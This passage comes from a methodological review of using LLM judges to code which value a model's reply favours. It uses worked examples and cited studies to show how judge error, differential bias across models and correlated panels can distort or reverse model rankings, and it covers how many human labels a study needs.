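All three raters were models, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't show how well people would agree with each other, or with any of the judges, on these replies. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns against treating agreement among models as agreement with humans. Its best judge matched human ratings of task quality about as closely as another human did, but was clearly further from them on two more subjective criteria.

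### Replies with no clear winner

Che and Wu tried to predict, from a model's internal activity, which value its reply would favour. They treated a reply as decisive if the judge's scores for the two values differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For ten pairs of values, nearly all involving helpfulness or autonomy, 81% of the replies from three Qwen models were decisive. For six other pairs, such as honesty against privacy, only 46% were (9,840 of 21,600).

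Che and Wu disclose that they left out the other 11,760 replies when they tested whether their method could predict the winning value and when they converted its readings into probabilities. Those results therefore cover only the decisive replies. If about 45% of the replies for a pair of values were decisive, and 60% of those favoured honesty, that would be only about 27% of all the replies for that pair. For one of the models, the method also appeared to predict worse when Che and Wu lowered the cut-off to include near ties, and better when they raised it to require a clearer winner.

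A near tie can mean that a reply served both values, as with scores of 90 and 85, or neither, as with scores of 10 and 5. The difference is five points either way, so publishing both scores would help distinguish these cases. The judge's instructions do settle one common ambiguity by requiring it to score what the reply provides and ignore caveats and stated intentions.

Che and Wu report no human check of the labels and suggest human judgments as a next step. They had the same judge rescore 1,000 replies with a second rubric, and 98.6% of the two-way labels stayed the same. The labels depend little on which of the two rubrics the judge used, but it could have made the same mistakes with both.

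### Is agreement between humans a fair ceiling?

Researchers often defend a judge by arguing that it shouldn't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks chatbot replies for violations of a rubric, had two people label each of 90 replies, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.76. The judge's kappa with the humans was within 0.05 of that, and the paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

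*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models hold their position when a user attacks it. Two people labelled 30 replies, and their kappa with each other was only 0.40, while the judge's kappa with them was 0.41 to 0.47. The paper infers that most errors come from ambiguous replies and not from a systematic failure of the judge.

A judge can agree with each coder more often than the coders agree with each other and still misjudge how often each value wins. Suppose two coders decide whether harm avoidance or a competing value won in each of 100 replies. They agree on 80, 40 for each value, and split on the other 20, with each coder choosing harm avoidance for ten of them. The judge matches the coders on the 80 and labels all 20 disputed replies as harm avoidance. It then agrees with each coder 90% of the time (a kappa of 0.80), while the coders agree with each other 80% of the time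 (a kappa of 0.60). Yet the judge labels 60% of the replies as harm avoidance, and each coder labels 50% that way. *Beyond Social Pressure* also reports that most disagreements fell near the boundary for partly giving in, but a judge that always resolved borderline cases the same way would produce that pattern too.

A judge can agree with the average of many coders more closely than two coders agree with each other, because the average is more stable than any one coder. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of experts correlated at 0.16, but the judge correlated at 0.72 with the average of 16 experts. This comparison favors the judge, since another expert would also correlate better with the average than with one colleague. If the experts are interchangeable, the expected correlation between one more expert and the average is about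 0.34, which is still well below the judge's 0.72.

A judge can predict the coders' average reading better than a single coder does, and that may be enough for a researcher. If the claim is that people like these coders would read model A's replies as favouring harm avoidance, the right test is whether the judge matches their typical reading without consistently erring towards one value. The researcher doesn't need to establish which reading of an ambiguous reply is correct.

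The claim then depends on who the coders were and how they rated. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items, some of them about moral choices. Each group's average ratings were highly reliable, but the two groups agreed less with each other. Their agreement was highest on a 0–5 scale and lowest on a 0–10 scale, and it differed between male and female students.

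### What to report

A study of value priorities should report how often the coders agreed before any discussion or vote, preferably for each pair of values. It should also say how many people coded each reply, what they were instructed to do when a reply served both values or neither, and how the researchers settled disputes. It should report the judge's agreement on the disputed replies alongside its overall agreement.

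Readers also need the share of undecided replies and the main result with and without them. In the running example, harm avoidance prevailed in 67% of the 150 replies on which the coders initially agreed. Across all 200 replies, it prevailed in 50% if every disputed reply counts for autonomy and in 75% if every one counts for harm avoidance. Its lead in this sample could therefore be anywhere from zero to 50 percentage points.

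## Can an accurate judge put two models in the wrong order?

Yes, a judge that labels more than 90% of replies correctly can still put two models in the wrong order if it makes different mistakes on each. Its labels can show model B favouring harm avoidance more often than model A when the opposite is true. Claims like those of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues about which values set one company's models apart from another's depend on such comparisons.

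### The same mistakes on both models

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, a comparison is safer than a percentage. The constant in the formula for the judged share, 1 − specificity, cancels when one model's share is subtracted from the other's:

judged gap = J × true gap

A judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.85 has a J of 0.80. If harm avoidance prevails in 60% of model A's replies and 55% of model B's, the judged shares are 63% and 59%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but A is still ahead. The order stays the same as long as J is positive, although a smaller gap takes more judged replies to detect, roughly in proportion to 1/J². A judge with a J of 0.20 would shrink the gap to one point and need about 25 times as many replies as a perfect judge.

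Collot and colleagues derive this formula, and it is their main reason for choosing judges by J. They simulated 100,000 cases in which a researcher picks one of three judges to rank five models. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, always orders judges as J does. Picking by balanced accuracy found the best judge for the ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. Each simulated judge had the same error rates for all five models, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. They say a good validation set must include replies from several models, to catch errors specific to one of them.

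### Different mistakes on each model

Differential error means that the judge's error rates differ from one evaluated model to another. A difference in style could cause it. Suppose that when model A gives the hiker the winter route, it gives only the route, while model B gives the same route surrounded by avalanche warnings. If the judge often takes the warnings for caution, it will mislabel more of B's autonomy replies than of A's:

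| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share favouring harm avoidance | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correct labels | 95% | 88% |
| Judged share | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Model A actually leads model B by five points, but the judge puts B ahead by about two. With the same number of replies from each model, the judge labels about 92% of them correctly and has a kappa of 0.83. A paper could report either figure as a successful validation.

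Whether the judge orders the models correctly depends on its net error on each one. It wrongly assigns 2% of A's replies to harm avoidance and 3% to autonomy, so A's harm-avoidance share comes out one point too low. For B the figures are 9% and about 3%, so B's share comes out about six points too high. The net errors differ by about seven points, which is more than A's true lead, so the judge puts B ahead.

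Correcting with pooled error rates would leave the order wrong, as in the ranking of several values. Here it would also widen B's false lead to nearly three points.

Judging more replies can make the wrong order look more reliable. With 1,000 replies per model, a two-point gap is well within sampling error, and a careful researcher would call the result a tie. With 10,000 per model, the gap is statistically significant but still in the wrong direction.

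Han and Kim found that extra verdicts often don't help. They looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which the human votes showed a clear winner. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same winner as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairs. At every sample size tested, Claude Sonnet failed to settle on the voters' winner in six pairs and Claude Opus in eight. Another judge, Luna, failed in 16. In these pairs, the judge either leaned towards the other chatbot or split its verdicts too evenly to pick a winner.

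### Do judges really treat models differently?

The best-documented pattern is that judges favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that, for every family tested, a model gets more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges of the same reply. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, since it fell by 61% after controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text. If familiar wording attracts support, a judge could also favour an unrelated model that writes in a similar way.

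Judges don't always favour related models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, so a researcher can't work out the direction of the error from the names of the companies. Most of the judges also chose the longer reply more often than humans did, 65% of the time on average compared with 60%. Longer replies may also have better content, but this tendency could favour whichever model writes more.

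*aipsy-judge* (2026) provides some evidence from judgments closer to values. Its three judges scored chatbot replies for psychological safety. The Gemini judge gave its own family's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The GPT-5 and Claude judges scored their own families' replies slightly lower than the other judges did. Some of Gemini's leniency was general, since it flagged failures in only 9.7% of crisis turns, compared with 30.8% for Claude. Leniency cancels out in a comparison of models if it raises every score by the same amount, but not if it favours one family. These comparisons are between judges, with no human labels to show which judge was right.

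In *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored a small Qwen model more than a point below the average of all the judges. They also scored each other below the average, but only by 0.71 and 0.23 points. Differences like these would exaggerate the gap between a strong model and a weak one, even if they didn't change the order.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, found no evidence that a Claude judge favoured Claude models. The judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35. The paper concludes that the Claude models did behave better. This is good evidence against a preference peculiar to the Claude judge, but all three judges could share a preference, for example for a style that Claude models use more often. The paper also reports a correlation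 of 0.84 with human ratings on 50 transcripts, but a correlation across transcripts from many models does not show whether the judge erred equally on each model.

### How large a gap settles the order?

A reader who knows only the judge's accuracy on each model can still trust the order of two models if the gap between their judged shares is larger than the sum of the judge's two error rates. Each judged share can differ from the true share by at most the judge's error rate on that model, so the gap can be off by at most that sum.

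If the judge is 95% accurate on each model, a judged gap of more than ten points puts the models in the right order, apart from sampling error. In the example above, the error rates are 5% and about 12%, so the gap would have to exceed about 17 points. A pooled accuracy figure gives the same bound if the validation set has the same number of replies from each model, because the two error rates then add up to twice the pooled error rate. It gives no bound if all the validated replies came from one model.

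A judge that is 95% accurate on each of two models can still show a gap of up to 10 percentage points between them when there is none. Suppose that harm avoidance prevails in half of each model's replies. On model A, the judge's only mistake is to label some autonomy replies as harm avoidance, and on model B it makes only the opposite mistake. If it mislabels 5% of each model's replies, its labels put harm avoidance at 55% for A and 45% for B.

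Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) state in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth at rate r for every model, it is sure to put two models in the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). The leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner et al. conclude that guaranteeing the right order would take agreement above 99% on each model.

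This is pessimistic, because it assumes that the judge's mistakes on one model all go in one direction and its mistakes on the other all go in the opposite direction. A judge's mistakes usually go both ways and partly cancel, and a judge that leans towards harm avoidance on one model will often do so on the other. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. High agreement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct order.

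Human labels for a random sample of each model's replies make it possible to estimate the judge's net error for that model instead of assuming the worst case. In the example, PPI would use these labels to correct the scores and rank A first again, but with only a few hundred labels, the estimates of net error are uncertain by several points.

### A reversal in real data

Fiedler shows the reversal with real models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the correct labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models.

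In biology, Gemma 3 was really ahead, with 76.6% of its answers correct against 71.8% for Qwen. The table gives J for each model and then the estimates of Gemma 3's lead, with 95% intervals:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True lead | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
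| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

Both judges put Qwen ahead by more than 11 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The published error rates show that nearly all of the error in this comparison came from the judges' low sensitivity on Gemma 3. Both accepted only about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Fiedler emphasizes the judges' low specificity on Gemma 3, but that helped Gemma 3 by letting more of its wrong answers pass.

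The two judges came from different companies, and one belonged to the same family as Gemma 3, yet they agreed on the wrong order.

The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers for both models. Reusing them reduces the labelling needed for a new model, but it requires error rates to be stable across models, as Lee and colleagues assume, and here they differed. The correction therefore only enlarged the false gap, from −0.127 to about −0.33 (−0.127 / 0.38).

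Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++, with human labels for each model's own answers, put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimates were nearly three times the true lead, and one interval did not contain the true lead. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels, neither interval contained it. Because J was so low, PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3's lead was probably larger by chance.

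These biology judges were inaccurate. The published rates imply that Mistral Large was right on about 65% of Gemma 3's answers and 82% of Qwen's. The mathematics results are a better test of a reasonably accurate judge. Gemma 4 was right on about 85% of Gemma 3's answers and 87% of Qwen's, with similar values of J (0.64 and 0.67). Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the raw judge scores put Qwen ahead by 3.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared correction increased Qwen's lead to 5.7 points. PPI++ reduced it to 0.8 points, with an interval that included the true difference.

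In law, the weaker judge, Mistral Large, did better by luck. It put both models' accuracy at about 70% when it was just over 30%, but the two errors were almost equal, so its estimate of the gap between them was nearly exact. Gemma 4 had a much higher J for both models but ranked the wrong one first, though its interval included zero. Across four subjects and two judges, the raw labels gave the wrong order in five of eight comparisons.

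Fiedler's results come from factual questions with an answer key, and the two evaluated models are small and old. The results do not show how often judges reverse comparisons of value priorities, but they are relevant to value coding because the same arithmetic applies to any binary label, whether the label records correctness or which of two values prevailed.

Studies of political and social texts come closer to value coding. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science. They then used the labels to compare groups of texts, for example to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. When human labels showed a significant difference, the models' labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 4% to 16% of cases, depending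 on the model. When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases.

Good agreement with human coders gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found labels with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93% that led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the models' mistakes did more harm than the same amount of random error would have, which suggests that the mistakes differed between the groups being compared. Those groups were sets of texts written by people, and the models that labelled them are no longer current. But the researchers had removed the texts on which the human coders disagreed, so value coding may well be harder.

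### How many human labels a comparison needs

A researcher might begin by checking whether the judge is equally accurate on both models. When accuracy is near 90%, estimating the difference in accuracy to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 280 labels per model. This follows from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.05, so n ≈ 277

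That is more than the 200 labels in the running example, but it still isn't enough, because a judge can be equally accurate on both models and make mistakes in opposite directions. The researcher therefore has to compare sensitivity and specificity too. Comparing specificity with the same precision takes about 280 replies that favour autonomy from each model. Only 40% of model A's replies do, so coders would have to label about 700 of model A's replies to find that many.

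Estimating the gap itself with PPI++, using a random sample of each model's replies, usually takes fewer human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's five-point lead in the example, the researcher would need about 1,530 human-labeled replies per model without the judge, or about 470 with PPI++ and unlimited judged replies. With PPI++ and only 200 human labels per model, the 95% interval would extend about five points either side of the estimate, so the researcher could easily fail to tell which model was ahead.

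These figures assume the two samples are independent. Coders can save work by labelling both models' replies to the same prompts, because part of the variation between prompts then cancels. If the correct labels for the two replies to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,530 falls by half.

In general, the number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the correct ones on a single model's replies. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can make one human label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, even with unlimited judged replies. In the running example, where the correlation was 0.66, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 177.

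Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the models they evaluate. If the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but its agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each human label.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge could reach 90% agreement by calling every answer correct, but its labels would carry no information. The most informative judge with 90% agreement would reject every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. For that judge, ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels would be as informative as at most 180 human labels alone.

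The theorem assumes two-valued labels and a random sample of replies. The judge's agreement and the model's score can be compared as measures of ability only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. When judging is much easier, or the evaluated model is much weaker than the judge, the saving can be larger. In the main experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two.

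A value-conflict prompt has no correct answer, so a judge cannot be better or worse at the task than the evaluated model, but the mathematical condition still applies. Because either value can be the one labelled 1, the limit holds whenever the judge's agreement is no higher than the share of replies in which the more common value prevails. If a model favours harm avoidance in 95% of its replies and the judge is right 93% of the time, the judge can at most make each human label count for two. A good judge can save more human labels when the replies are more evenly split. In the reversal example, one human label could count for about five for model A and about 2.4 for model B.

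*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, a level it estimates is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends having the judge rate everything, then collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items where the judge is a poor guide. In the reversal example, that means labelling about three of model B's replies for every two of model A's. This reduces the total number of labels only slightly, from about 940 to about 900.

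## Does agreement on single replies carry over to a ranking of many models?

Agreement on single replies does not reliably carry over to a ranking of many models. The ranking depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on whether they shift every model's score by about the same amount. A judge that often disagrees with human coders about single replies can therefore still rank twelve models much as they would, and even one that nearly always agrees with them can get much of the ranking wrong.

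### Which mistakes average out

Suppose twelve models answer prompts in which harm avoidance conflicts with autonomy. The true share of replies in which harm avoidance prevails averages 50% across the models, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A very poor judge has a 60% chance of labeling each reply correctly, regardless of which model wrote it or which value prevailed, so its kappa against the correct labels is about 0.2.

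Because this judge's J is only 0.20, it compresses the spread from 20 points to 4. Chance also pushes each judged share up or down, but by less as the judge labels more replies:

| Replies judged per model | Typical chance error | Correlation of judged and true shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

Kappa is about 0.2 in every row. Dorner and colleagues' simulated judge could rank models almost perfectly even though it made random mistakes 40% of the time, because those mistakes average out over many replies.

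More replies don't help if the judge treats some models differently from others, like the judge that mistook one model's avalanche warnings for caution. The judge's bias on a model is its net error on that model minus its average net error on all twelve. Subtracting the average removes error that shifts every score equally, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Once chance errors are negligible, each judged share is the true share plus the leaning plus a constant. If the leanings are unrelated to the true shares, they add to the variance of the judged shares but not to their covariance with the true ones. The correlation across models is then:

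correlation = spread of true shares / √(spread of true shares² + spread of leanings²)

The table shows the result when the leanings have a spread of 0.05. The figures in its last two columns hold if true shares and leanings each follow a bell curve.

| Spread of true shares | Correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 15% |
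| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 38% |

Leanings of this size can occur even when agreement on single replies is excellent. A judge that codes 92% of each model's replies correctly has a kappa of about 0.84 when the shares are near one half, but its net error on any one model can still reach eight points.

If J is below 1, the formula must include the compressed spread. With a J of 0.80, the 0.71 in the table falls to 0.62. The judge's leanings may also be related to the true shares. If it leans towards the models that favour harm avoidance most, it exaggerates the gaps between models and the correlation rises. Leaning towards those that favour it least lowers the correlation and can make it negative.

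### Closely matched models

A correlation of 0.97 across twelve varied models is weak evidence that the third is really ahead of the fourth. With a spread of 0.05, the judge's leanings on two models typically differ by about seven points (0.05 × √2). Regardless of the other ten models, the judge will therefore reverse two models whose true shares are five points apart about 24% of the time, two that are two points apart about 39% of the time, and two that are 20 points apart almost never.

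Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, using 12 judges and 18 models. The best combinations of judge, prompts and scoring method ranked the models almost as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with rank correlations above 0.95. Gao and colleagues then recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose human ratings were too uncertain to show which model was ahead, so any wrong order was the judge's error.

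Tau fell sharply for almost every judge. In one test with GPT-4o as the judge, tau was 25 points lower for pairs of models within about 40 rating points of each other. On Arena's scale, a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of contests. That difference is small but typical between successive versions of a model.

More varied models can raise the correlation, but they can also lower it if they add more to the spread of the leanings than to the spread of the true scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* has an extreme example from search. Some of its ranking systems used language models, and the others were artificial rankings built from the human relevance labels, with deliberate errors added to make some worse than others. The three usable judges reached a tau of 0.60 to 0.87 within the artificial group, but only 0.03 to 0.14 across all the systems.

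The judges strongly favoured the systems that used language models. On one set of queries, the best artificial ranking, which was built from the human labels, scored 0.89 under those labels, and the best language-model system scored 0.75. Under the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, they scored 0.86 and 0.95. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the artificial ranking benefits from any mistakes in the human labels. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* also found errors when the judge compared language-model systems with each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed one difference that was highly significant under the human labels and reported another as significant that was not significant under them.

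### Poor labels, good rankings

Some of the clearest evidence that bad labels can produce a good ranking also comes from search. *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams used language models to grade how well passages answered search queries. The 42 sets of grades covered about 4,400 passages on a four-point scale. The organisers used each set to rank the same search systems, then compared that ranking with the one from human grades.

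Tau was at least 0.82 for every set of grades, even though kappa was never above 0.29. The two sets that ranked the systems best, each with a tau of 0.95, had a kappa of 0.18. One set with a kappa of 0.06 had a tau of 0.87. The set with the highest kappa had a tau of 0.90, which was about average.

Human graders gave the passages an average of 0.90 out of 3. The published counts imply averages of 0.50 and 1.46 for the two best rankers, so one was much too strict and the other much too lenient. Each still ranked the systems well because it was strict or lenient towards all of them.

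A judge's mistakes are more likely to distort a ranking in value coding than in search evaluation. When two search systems return the same passage, both receive the same grade for it, so a mistake affects them equally. Two chatbots write different replies to the same prompt, so the judge may misread one model's habits but not the other's.

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of how well AI judges rank chatbots. They used ten language models, each asked for judgments in four ways, and eight reward models, which developers train to score replies. These 48 judges scored the replies of 63 models to 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, so it ordered about one pair of models in twelve differently from Chatbot Arena. The way of asking for a judgment mattered almost as much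 as the choice of language model.

The study's judges are old, but it is still useful for the two traits it measured. One is decisiveness, a tendency to exaggerate the gap between a strong model and a weak one. When voters chose the stronger model in about 80% of contests, Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose it in more than 90%. The other is bias, measured as the spread of a judge's errors across models after allowing for its decisiveness. This is close to the spread of leanings in the formula above.

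More decisive judges ranked the models better (a correlation of 0.55) and more biased judges ranked them worse (−0.56), as the formula predicts. A decisive judge exaggerates the true gaps between models, which makes it harder for its biases to reverse them. Many judges shared the same biases. They often put the model Athene-70B first, and their median rank for one version of GPT-4 was 38th, though voters had placed it 27th.

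Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a judge picks the better of two replies. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the two tests used different prompts and some developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using a single set of replies and human preferences. They ordered their 12 judges by accuracy on single comparisons and again by how well they ranked the models, and the two orders differed substantially. The judge that agrees best with humans on single comparisons may therefore not be the best one for ranking models.

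### Scales with more than two labels

Equal error rates and a positive J guarantee that the models keep their order only when there are two labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved that with three or more labels, even an unlimited number of replies may not reveal the true order without human labels or other outside information.

For example, suppose a reply scores 2 if it favours harm avoidance, 1 if it is balanced and 0 if it favours autonomy. The judge's only mistake, which it makes equally often for both models, is to score 20% of balanced replies as 2:

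| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours harm avoidance (2) | 45% | 20% |
| Balanced (1) | 15% | 60% |
| Favours autonomy (0) | 40% | 20% |
| True average | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Judged average | 1.08 | 1.12 |

The judge correctly scores 97% of model A's replies and 88% of model B's, but it ranks B higher. Model B gains more from the judge's mistake because it writes more balanced replies. A judge with consistent error rates can therefore, in effect, favor some models over others, because models differ in the kinds of reply they write. This problem can affect value studies because many of them use scales like the 0 to 6 scale of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. Vossler and colleagues note that a large enough difference between two models can still show which one ranks higher.

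### Five judges and nine models

Han and Kim designed their study to test directly whether judges can be unreliable on single items but dependable for rankings. They preregistered the predictions that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. The first prediction held, but the median tau was only 0.67.

Nine models make 36 pairs. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered two pairs differently from the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking.

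The rankings alone can't show that Luna has strong leanings and Haiku doesn't. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that contained 95% of the simulated results. With so few models, a few chance reversals change tau a lot. For two unrelated rankings, tau typically differs from zero by about 0.27 with nine models, compared with 0.09 with 63.

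To look for leanings, Han and Kim pooled the contests by the company that made each model, which gave them about 900 to 2,200 contests for each figure. The table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored a company's models than the voters did, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | 0.89 |
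| Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | 0.89 |
| Opus | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | 0.67 |
| Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | 0.17 |

These differences are far too consistent to be random. The two best judges also had leanings about as large as those of Opus and Sonnet. The voters had ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Haiku and Flash-Lite leaned the same way and so exaggerated the voters' order, much like the decisive judges in *JuStRank*, while Luna leaned the opposite way and nearly erased that order.

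The same judges might do worse on a different set of models. If voters had preferred Anthropic's models and the judges' leanings had stayed the same, Haiku's leaning would have moved its ranking away from the human one. A high tau can therefore reflect a chance match between a judge's leanings and the models in the study.

### Does a second judge help?

Researchers who have no human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges on the 23 pairs that had a clear human winner:

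| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a clear winner | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, but it left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite added nothing, because both had made the same single mistake. Their leanings in the previous table are also nearly identical, although the two judges come from different companies.

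A second judge is therefore useful mainly for detecting problems. If two judges often disagree, at least one is unreliable for the task, but if they agree, a researcher without human labels can't tell whether both are right or both share a bias. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may also reflect its settings more than the model itself.

Larger panels have the same weakness. The majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. If the errors of any two judges correlate at r, the average of n equally good judges is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With r at 0.3, eight judges are as precise as 2.6 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is more precise than 3.3 independent ones.

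Mueller (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) found a limit of this kind in peer review. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

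Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that several near-copies of one judge don't outvote the rest. But good judges also agree with each other, because they are often right about the same items. A rule based only on agreement could have discounted Haiku and Flash-Lite and given Luna more influence. Researchers need some human labels to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

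### What a single vote can show

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, in September 2026. Its main finding was that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Twelve models judged 1,460 contests in the analysis. Han and Kim report that even when all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

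This suggests that the judges share a bias, but disagreement among users could also explain it. Each contest had only one voter, and users often want different things. If 61% of users preferred the same reply in each contest, judges who always chose that reply would still match a randomly chosen voter only 61% of the time. The figure would also be 61% if users all agreed and the judges were wrong in 39% of the contests. Several votes on each contest would help separate these explanations.

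Han and Kim's data have the same limitation. Their three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of contests, against 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, because every competent judge would disagree with an unusual vote. Such votes probably account for much of the shared disagreement. They largely cancel out over many contests, and when results were combined across contests, the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs.

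A single vote is weak evidence about a particular reply, but many votes together can be good evidence about which of two models users prefer. A judge can have a low kappa against the votes and still rank models well, partly because some of the disagreement comes from noise in the votes rather than from the judge's errors.

### From preference votes to value codes

A vote records which reply a user liked better, while a value code records which value a reply favoured. A user may prefer either the cautious or the direct answer about the avalanche because it is better written, so a judge that predicts the vote correctly may still misread the value. The results from Chatbot Arena show how leanings can distort a ranking, but not how large a judge's leanings would be in value coding.

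Ranking models by quality may also be easier for a judge than ranking them by value priorities. A stronger model tends to write better replies, so a judge can place it correctly from general signs of quality. Those signs don't help it decide which of two equally capable models more often puts harm avoidance first. If recent models also have similar value priorities, the judge's own leanings affect the ranking more.

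Estimating the leanings from 200 randomly chosen replies per model would take 2,400 human labels for twelve models. If the judge is 90% accurate, the estimate of its net error on each model would have a standard error of about 0.022. With 50 replies per model, the standard error would be about 0.045, nearly as large as the leanings in the examples above.

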